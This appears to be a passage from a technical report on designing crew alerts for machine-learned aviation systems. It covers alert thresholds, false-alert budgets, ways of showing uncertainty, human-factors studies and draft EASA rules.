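When a monitor rejects an image, the aircraft can switch to another source without telling the pilots, show them a falling confidence figure, sound an alert or remove the output. An alert interrupts pilots who may already be busy, and frequent false alerts make them doubt the others. Designers therefore need a rule for when the system's doubt justifies interrupting the crew.

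### The cost threshold

Suppose a right decision costs nothing, a false alert costs F and a miss costs M, on any common scale. If the probability of a hazard is p, silence costs pM on average and an alert costs (1 − p)F. The alert is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alert counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, the threshold for alerting the crew is a 1% probability of a hazard. At 2%, the expected loss is 1.98 for silence and 0.98 for an alert. At 0.5%, it is 0.495 for silence and 0.995 for an alert.

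The rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them directly with a ratio of costs. If the system reports 0.5% when the true probability is 2%, the crew don't get an alert when they should. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 1,000 images with a reported hazard probability of 1%, about 10 should show a hazard, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17.

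A position error also has to be converted into a hazard probability, which depends on where the aircraft is. Suppose the camera's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 metres. An aircraft that followed the camera down to a runway 45 metres wide would have about a 6% chance of landing off the side, well above the 1% threshold. Three miles out, the same error does little harm because the pilots have time to correct it.

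Doubt is also an imperfect sign of danger. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drone flights, found that signs of uncertainty preceded 64% to 89% of unsafe states by at least a few seconds. The other 11% to 36% came without any significant sign of uncertainty, so an uncertainty alert would have missed them at any threshold.

The harm from each kind of error also depends on the crew. If pilots would catch half of the hazards without help, a miss does half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 2%. The formula also treats each alert separately, but a false alert makes the crew less likely to believe the next one. At a threshold of 1%, an alert that only just qualifies is false 99 times in 100. F should include this loss of trust, but it is hard to measure, and designers who leave it out will set the threshold too low.

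### An alert budget

A monitor that checks the output ten times a second performs 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects 1 good output in 10,000, it produces 3.6 false alerts an hour.

The usual remedy is persistence, which means alerting only after several checks in a row have failed. If errors were independent, requiring two failures in a row would cut the rate of false alerts to 36,000 × 0.0001² = 0.00036 an hour, or one in about 2,800 hours. But successive images are too similar for their errors to be independent.

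| Failed checks required | Extra wait | False alerts per hour, independent errors | If half of false rejections lead to another | If nine in ten do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | none | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.00036 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | practically none | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.9 s | practically none | practically none | 0.17 |

The table counts every check at which the rule is met, so it counts a long run of false rejections several times, although pilots would probably hear it as one alert. Even so, it is dangerous to assume that false rejections are independent. If half of them are followed by another at the next check, the two-in-a-row rule is met 5,000 times as often as a calculation assuming independence predicts.

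Persistence also delays real alerts. At 140 knots on a normal approach, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second, so it loses about 35 feet during a 2.9-second wait. The delay grows if the monitor catches a real fault on only 80% of checks. Ten failures in a row would then take about four seconds on average, because a single passed check restarts the count. A rule that requires eight failures in the last ten checks allows for two passed checks, but it lets more false alerts through.

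Waiting can help when the evidence improves with time. Wickens and Colcombe make this point about traffic alerts, since two aircraft's paths become easier to predict as they approach each other. A runway likewise fills more of the image as the aircraft descends. Designers could therefore use a longer wait early in the approach and a shorter one near the ground, where the crew have less time.

The false-alert budget is more useful when set per approach than per hour. A five-minute approach contains 3,000 checks, so the single-check rule gives 0.3 false alerts per approach. Suppose the airline will accept one false alert in 1,000 approaches, which is 300 times fewer. If the hazard occurs on one approach in 10,000, pilots would still get about ten false alerts for each real one. The budget also covers the whole cockpit. Ten learned functions that each met this limit would together give one false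 alert in 100 approaches, or about five a year for a pilot who flies 500 approaches a year.

### Five ways to handle doubt

| Option | What the pilots notice | Where it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous confidence display | A level or trend, if they look | A decision they are already weighing | They are looking elsewhere |
| Graded alert | A signal that shows how likely the hazard is | A hazard they can check | They ignore the lowest grade |
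| Single alert | One signal | An urgent condition with one response | False alerts teach them to ignore it |
| Silent fallback | Nothing, or a small status change | Another source is just as good | They don't know that they have lost a backup |
| Withdrawal | The output disappears | Conditions outside the system's limits | They lose help when they need it most |

### Confidence on continuous display

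The most relevant evidence from pilots concerns icing. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence update continually. The display showed both the current confidence level and its recent trend, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

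The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that confidence information can help pilots decide whether to follow advice. It is much weaker evidence that a confidence display would draw their attention to a problem they were not thinking about, because the pilots in this experiment were dealing with ice on approach after approach. A confidence bar could go unnoticed, as the falling speed did on Turkish 1951.

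The same NDIA presentation recommends showing such cues only when a user's trust clearly needs correcting, rather than continuously. It draws on work by Okamura and Yamada, in which every kind of cue worked better than no cue. The aircraft would have to infer misplaced trust from what the pilots do, for example when they keep following the camera after its confidence has dropped.

Outside aviation, confidence displays have had mixed effects. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users felt less confident in their decisions when the forecast showed its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so the drop does not show that the display made their decisions worse. A pilot who becomes less sure of a doubtful position is reacting sensibly. In its position paper *AI in civil aviation*, IFALPA, the international pilots' federation,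 rejects using branding to build trust in AI and argues that trust should follow from transparency, certification and training.

The format in which a system shows its doubt also matters. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic-light colours. In an online study, 104 people matched customer emails to standard replies that an AI had ranked. The two groups reported similar workload, but their results differed when the AI ranked a wrong reply first.

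In one such case, the wrong reply had a score of 0.50 and a yellow light, while the correct one had 0.24 and a red light. Of the 53 people who saw numbers, 51 answered correctly, compared with 43 of the 51 who saw colours. In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. The colour group did better this time, with 45 of 51 correct against 35 of 53. Markus and colleagues did not randomise the order of the emails, and two cases are too few for a general rule. Still, they suggest that colours can hide a useful difference or exaggerate a small one, depending on where the designer sets the boundaries.

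### Does it help to grade alerts by likelihood?

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, has different levels for how probable the hazard is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed it in 1988. They reported that it could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load on them, but they tested only four participants.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did calculations while an alarm system checked containers for faults. One version of the system showed every alert in red. The other gave the same number of alerts but split them into 16 red ones, 14 of them true, and 52 amber ones, which meant a container was "possibly" faulty. Some participants could inspect a container before deciding, and others could not.

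| Alert | Acted on when they could not check | Checked first when they could |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single red alert | 67% | 92% |
| Red alert in the graded system | 99% | 37% |
| Amber alert in the graded system | 31% | 92% |

Participants with the graded system got more calculations right, presumably because they spent less time responding to doubtful alerts or checking probable ones. They also made fewer wrong decisions about the containers when they could not check the alerts, but when they could, both groups made equally few errors.

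A later experiment by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) raises doubts about adding alert levels. It compared graded systems with two single alarms, one sensitive and one cautious. About 43% of the sensitive alarm's alerts were true, compared with 69% of the cautious alarm's. The reported settings imply that the sensitive alarm missed about 1 fault in 30 and the cautious alarm about 8 in 30. Yet participants with the cautious alarm let the fewest faults through, because they followed it every time, while most of those with the sensitive alarm answered only some of its alerts. Of the 14 people with a four-level system, 10 ignored most of its lowest alerts and half responded to nearly all of the next level up, so many in effect turned it into a single cautious alarm.

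This result weighs against setting the threshold by cost alone, because the formula leaves out how people respond to an alarm that is usually wrong. But it doesn't justify a cautious threshold on a flight deck. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, whereas a hazard on approach may occur once in 10,000 flights. To make 69% of alerts true at that rate, designers would need a far better monitor or would have to accept many more misses. Missing a hazard in flight is also more serious than missing a container, for which participants lost two points.

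The results with pilots are less favourable. Wickens and Colcombe gave 24 student pilots, 12 in each of two experiments, traffic alerts with either two or three levels. The extra level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment it increased the average error on the flying task from about 265 to 282, and in both it slowed some responses when flying was difficult. In a dissertation with four experiments, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not offset the harm from more false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 study reflected the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency than to likelihood.

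A further problem is that red and amber already indicate urgency on a flight deck. If amber could also mean "probably false", a pilot could not tell whether an amber message described a definite fault that could wait or a possible fault that was urgent. Alerts would need separate wording for likelihood, such as "possible", and pilots would have to learn a second scale.

### One short alert or an assistant to question?

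A single alert is easier to learn, and recent work with pilots supports keeping it short. Arnold and colleagues (2025) built LISA, which compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives a brief, actionable alert. They tested it against a voice-activated language model that could look up aviation information. Pilots using LISA avoided most crashes, while those using the language model overwhelmingly failed to.

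Apart from the difference in length, LISA gave its alerts unprompted, while the pilots had to think of a question to ask the language model. Language models have improved since, but a better one would still be of little use to a crew who had not realised they needed to ask.

A larger European trial may add evidence. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a simulator study in autumn 2025 in which 21 commercial pilots flew three situations with and without an assistant from the JARVIS project. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, and wanted to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. CORDIS gives no results because the team was still evaluating the data. The assistant also helped with clearances, decisions and landing preparations, so the trial may show little about alerts for low confidence.

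### When the aircraft should switch without an alert

A silent fallback requires no attention or action from the crew. If the camera becomes unreliable and a radio landing aid gives equally good guidance, the aircraft can switch to the radio aid immediately. An unnecessary switch does little harm, so designers can set the threshold for switching much lower than the threshold for an alert.

The danger is that the crew do not know they have lost a backup. If the radio signal then fails, they discover both losses at once. African Pilot (2026) reports that IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association consider silent failure unacceptable unless the operator can clearly identify it. A status line such as "camera off, radio guidance" would meet that concern without a sound. If no equally good source of guidance remains, the crew need an alert.

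Withdrawing guidance makes sense when a system is outside its operational design domain, because even a confident output may be wrong there. But the combined monitors that Dario and colleagues tested would trigger withdrawal far too often, and an output that vanishes and returns every few seconds would be worse than none. Once withdrawn, guidance should therefore stay off until the pilots select it again, unlike the flight director bars on Air France 447, which came back by themselves.

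### Low confidence, failure and disagreement

These three conditions call for different responses, so one general "AI fault" light would be a poor design. For each condition, the crew need to know what they have lost, what still works, what to do and how long they have. In the examples below, an aircraft at 1,000 feet is using a camera to find the runway, with GPS and a radio landing aid also available. The messages and heights are invented.

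| | Low confidence | Failure | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Camera position poor | Camera guidance lost | Camera and GPS differ |
| What they have lost | The accuracy needed below 500 feet | All guidance from the camera | Assurance that either position is right |
| What still works | GPS and the radio aid | GPS and the radio aid | The radio aid |
| What to do | Change to the radio aid by 500 feet, or go around | Change to the radio aid now, or go around | Follow the radio aid, or go around |
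| Time available | About 40 seconds | A few seconds if the camera is steering the aircraft | About 40 seconds at most |

Low confidence should first appear as a silent mark beside the guidance. It should become an alert only when the remaining accuracy is too poor for what the aircraft is about to do and the crew still have time to act. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, gives this approach some support. The controllers worked safely with imperfect tools because they had learned where those tools were dependable and how to work around them elsewhere. They learned this from daily use and from colleagues. Pilots could hardly learn an alert's limits that way if they met it only once a year.

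The system should withdraw its output when it shows a failure message, so that nobody follows a frozen position. The message also has to distinguish a failed camera from a failed monitor. If only the monitor has failed, the position may still be correct, but nothing is checking it. "Camera unchecked" would then be more accurate than "camera lost", although the safe response near the ground may be the same.

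When two sources disagree, pilots have to decide which to believe. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots. They most often reported conflicts about weather, typically between a certified source in the panel and an uncertified app on a tablet. Most trusted the certified source and acted on it, partly because their training and the rules required them to. Certification can't guide the choice when both sources are certified, as a landing camera and GPS presumably would be, so the alert should name a third source that can settle the disagreement. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a related design, an interface that identifies an unreliable sensor among GPS, inertial and laser measurements and lets the pilot change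 it.

Telling the crew what to do is also risky. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had one that described the condition, and nine had one that told them how to respond. Both kinds of aid helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid told them how to respond. Sarter and colleagues conclude that describing the condition may be safer unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

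A disagreement message still has to give the crew an action to take, and it should recommend only actions that are safe whichever source is wrong. Going around is usually safe in either case, if the aircraft can fly the go-around without using either disputed position. The message should not recommend "Turn right to the runway", because that is safe only if the camera is correct.

The evidence behind these proposals is uneven, and none of the trials tested the messages above.

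| Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show confidence while pilots are weighing the system's advice | Crew evidence: 30 instructor pilots with an icing aid |
| Describe the condition when the right response is uncertain | Crew evidence: 27 pilots with icing aids |
| Give a short alert without waiting for a question | Crew evidence: one trial, in which the systems differed in several ways |
| Name a third source in a disagreement | Inference, supported by a survey of pilots |
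| Stay quiet until low confidence affects the next step | Inference |
| Withdraw a failed output and keep it off | Inference from Air France 447 |
| Recommend only actions that are safe whichever source is wrong | Inference from the icing trial |
| Give one message per cause | Inference from accidents |

### How the proposals fare against the accidents

Air France 447 shows why a warning system should not appear to indicate safety when its data are invalid. If the monitor loses its input, "camera unchecked" should replace the normal display, and any active alert should stay on. A monitor can also fail silently, as the takeoff warnings did at Detroit and Dallas, so the aircraft should test it before each approach and report the result.

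In the harder case of Turkish 1951, a low-confidence message would not have appeared, because the computer had labelled the false height normal. A disagreement message could have appeared, since the other altimeter was right. But the crew would still have had to work out how "altimeters differ" related to the thrust levers. To help them, the message would have had to include an instruction to control thrust by hand.

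The cascades of alerts on Air France 447 and the 737 MAX show why one cause should produce one message. On the camera system, ice on the lens could cause low confidence, a breach of the operating limits and a disagreement with GPS within the same second. The logic should then display only "camera guidance lost", because that already tells the crew not to use the camera. It must still display any separate GPS fault.

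The 737 MAX also shows why a disagreement message must lead to an action. The AOA DISAGREE alert would not have done that even if it had worked. It would have been better for the aircraft to disable MCAS when the vanes disagreed and alert the crew that it was off. That would have ended the repeated nose-down trim without the pilots having to diagnose the fault, though they would still have had to fly with a false stick shaker and two sets of airspeeds.

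## What do aviation regulators require of a learned system's alerts?

If a manufacturer put the camera system's messages on an airliner today, binding rules would govern how the alerts look and sound, but there are only draft rules for the learned system that triggers them. The binding rules, section 25.1322 and its European equivalent, cover crew alerts regardless of the kind of software that produces them. The most developed drafts come from EASA, which published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021.

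### Four levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems into four levels by how much they do without a human. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains their subdivisions in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rules. The examples in the table are invented.

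| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Software that files engine data for later study |
| 1A, 1B | Assists a human, in 1B with decisions | A camera that shows pilots where the runway is |
| 2A, 2B | Decides or acts under human oversight, as a cooperating (2A) or collaborating (2B) partner | A camera that steers the autopilot while pilots watch |
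| 3A, 3B | Acts with little or no human intervention, which a human can override in 3A but not in 3B | An aircraft that lands with no pilot on board |

In that paper, EASA treats alerting as part of human oversight, together with training, responsibility, override and recovery, and adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It gives no separate list of alerting duties for each level.

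At Level 1, the pilots act on the system's output, so an alert that reaches them before they act can prevent the harm. At Level 2, the system may already have acted, so the alert also has to tell the pilots what the system did and how to undo it. MCAS was ordinary software, but it shows how oversight can be merely nominal, since Lion Air's pilots could not oversee a system that their manual did not mention.

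The level describes a system's authority but gives little indication of how much harm an error can do. An assistant that only summarises alerts would be at Level 1, yet one omission could leave the crew planning the flight around an aircraft system they were about to lose. EASA therefore uses safety impact as a second criterion, and wants the amount of evidence to depend on how heavily people rely on the learned system.

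The result depends on how EASA measures pilots' reliance on the system. The FAA once classed the takeoff warning as non-essential because pilots were supposed to set and check the flaps without it. A manufacturer could make the same argument for almost any Level 1 system, since the pilot always makes the decision. The argument fails if pilots stop looking for a hazard while the system is silent.

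### From concept paper to proposed rules

The second version of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its worked examples include a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxi system from Boeing. The chapter on human factors comes closest to covering alerts, with sections on explaining outputs to users, interface style, and managing errors and failures. EASA cautioned that the paper was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants can use it until formal rules exist, and EASA can cite it in individual certification projects.

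EASA began the formal rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover technical assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The wording may still change.

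This first proposal is general. In Halldale's article, CAE, which trains pilots and builds simulators, describes the proposal's requirements as high-level, independent of technology, and intended for training, operations and air traffic management. A second proposal is meant to apply them to each field. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but AVweb still described it as a future step in September. The second proposal may matter more for cockpit alerts, because in the terms of reference for this work EASA lists all related certification specifications among the texts it intends to amend, and these could include the European version of 25.1322.

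EASA also expected some of the technical detail to come from industry. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA wrote in 2024 that the methods it would accept for showing compliance depended partly on the progress of such standards. It is unclear whether the group had finished the standard by October 2026.

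In June 2026, EASA released a draft third version of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems (Level 3), and took comments on it until 12 August. In some Level 3 operations, the only human would be at a distance, or there would be none, so an alert might have to cross a data link to reach anyone.

### Limits, degraded performance and confidence

EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define the domain in which each system operates and show that their training and test data represent it. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for. These demands are sensible, but defining a limit does not ensure that the crew are alerted when it is exceeded. Dario and colleagues' rule monitor, for example, could not enforce its own limit on fog. An applicant would also need to show how the aircraft measures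 each limit and what the crew see when it cannot measure one.

EASA would require organisations to monitor a system in service for degraded performance by setting measurable indicators, detecting deviations from them and keeping records. Most of this monitoring happens on the ground. Suppose a landing camera gives a bad position on 1 approach in 2,000, and the rate rises to 1 in 500 after several airports repaint their runways. Over 10,000 approaches, an analyst would find about 20 bad positions instead of the expected 5, enough to start an investigation. But the crew on one of those 20 approaches need to know within seconds that the position is bad, and the analysis can't tell them in time.

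In-service monitoring could still have prevented at least one of the accidents, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. Mandatory checks of recorded data for deviations would have exposed the aircraft's false height readings, most of which pilots had not reported.

The proposal also excludes safety-related systems that learn during operation. Manufacturers would retrain the system offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. This makes alerts easier to certify, because the aircraft uses the same threshold that engineers tested. The exclusion may also rule out the versions of conformal prediction that adjust their error bound during operation, depending on whether EASA counts such an adjustment as learning.

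EASA is less specific about telling users how far to trust an output. It told Halldale that the proposals address uncertainty in outcomes, and that operators must understand a system's limitations well enough to intervene safely. In its conference paper, EASA notes that people may trust a system too much or too little. In slides on the proposal, it moved over-reliance from the ethics requirements to those on human factors. Over-reliance fits better there, since the icing experiment showed that changing the display can help pilots judge an aid better.

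The conference paper gives no figures for when information should appear or how much there should be. Explanations should suit "the safety and operational context", and authorities should ask whether the human's role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". Read strictly, those phrases would rule out a lot. A paragraph explaining the camera's uncertainty would not suit the operational context at 200 feet. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS would have failed on abnormal operations because it left out the other alerts.

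### How this compares with 25.1322

EASA's AI framework mainly covers whether the learned system works within its limits and whether anyone can tell when it does not. Section 25.1322 applies once there is something to announce to the crew. For the camera, EASA's framework would call for evidence that the monitor detects an iced lens, and Section 25.1322 would determine whether "camera guidance lost" appears in red or amber.

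An alert that expresses doubt fits badly into 25.1322, which classifies alerts by urgency but not by likelihood. "Camera position poor" may indicate a dangerous error or no error at all. An applicant could classify it by the response it calls for, which would make it a caution at three miles and perhaps a warning near the ground. The second proposal would be a good place to settle how such alerts should be classified.

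Neither text gives an acceptable rate of false alerts. EASA's conference paper lists questions that authorities can put to applicants. The question on the human role covers alerts, but none covers how often an alert will be wrong, how it will combine with the alerts already on the flight deck, or how many crews have tried it. Two applicants could answer every question even if one accepted a false alert in every 1,000 approaches and the other accepted one in every 100,000.

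The combined load is hard to test even for a careful applicant. Adding one checklist to the A380's 1,220 creates 1,220 new pairs of checklists. Tests with crews are also limited by scale. If 20 crews out of 20 respond correctly to a new message, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of crews would get it wrong (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty crews are enough to find a badly confusing message but far too few to show that almost every crew will understand it.

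On these last two points, the FAA's 2010 guidance is more useful than the general AI proposals, because its advice to test alerts in combination and with varied pilots also applies to a learned system's alerts. The FAA appears to have issued no alerting requirements specifically for learned systems, and its rule 25.1322 has no counterpart to EASA's levels. An American applicant would therefore have to show that messages about confidence and operating limits satisfy a rule written for events such as pump failures and engine fires.

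### What pilots' associations want

In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA responded to the regulators' plans with a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. The two pilots' groups ask that an AI system only ever present options, and that it show how it selected them and give its confidence in each. They want AI systems to meet the same certification standard as any other aircraft system. They warn that a system at the edge of its design domain may stop responding, or may invent an answer without making this clear to the user.

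That warning describes the two failures an alert most needs to cover, silence and a confident error. The demand for options suits a decision that allows some time, such as where to divert. It suits a terrain warning much less, because "pull up" works by leaving the crew nothing to choose. The trial of icing aids favours the associations' view when the right response is uncertain, but a list of options would delay the crew by seconds when one response is safe whatever the cause.

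The associations also consider "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including the runway detectors, because engineers can't trace how they reach an answer, as they can with a fire-loop rule. A less strict reading would allow such a network if people could inspect the monitor that checks it, as they can with Valentin and colleagues' geometry check.

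ECA objects to more than the alerts. It told Halldale that regulators should avoid rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, which amounts to opposing Level 2 on the flight deck for now. If Mitchell is right that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, the disagreement will have little practical effect for some years.

A second paper, IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), would affect any learned system that moves the controls or the thrust levers, though it is not specific to AI. It calls for a clear indication whenever such a system becomes unavailable or reconfigures itself, and for an immediate way to undo the change. If Boeing had followed this principle, the MAX crews would have known that MCAS existed and when it was active. However, pilots could also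 bring back guidance that the aircraft had withdrawn for good reason, so the system would need to keep showing that the camera was outside its limits.

The joint paper would also restrict the use of brain signals to detect missed alarms. ECA and IFALPA regard such data as deeply personal and insist that brain monitoring be voluntary, so an aircraft could not depend on it to decide when to repeat a warning.

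### Should regulators set one threshold?

EASA argues that the effort spent on assurance should match the risk, and the same reasoning supports setting alert thresholds separately for each application. A needless go-around does far less harm than a wrong response to a false stall warning just after takeoff, so a threshold strict enough for stall warnings would silence many useful alerts on approach.

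Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an undated *Aviation Week* article, that the first uses to be approved might be alerts for landings likely to overrun the runway, followed by the detection of other aircraft. An overrun alert has to be right within a few seconds of touchdown, whereas a traffic detector may have longer, and the pilots can sometimes check it by looking out of the window.

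The 737 MAX is the case against leaving everything to the applicant, because Boeing relied on its own poorly tested assumptions about pilots. An applicant who picks a false-alert rate also has a commercial interest in choosing one that its system can meet. EASA plans to limit how critical the first AI systems may be, which would reduce the damage from a bad choice but would not improve the choice itself.

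A workable rule would require each applicant to publish its own figure, per approach or per flight, and the hazard rate it assumed, rather than set a common figure for all. The applicant would then have to count the new alerts together with those already in the cockpit and test the worst combinations with ordinary airline crews. Manufacturers could still choose their own threshold, and the regulator would have something to check it against. EASA could still add this rule to the second proposal.
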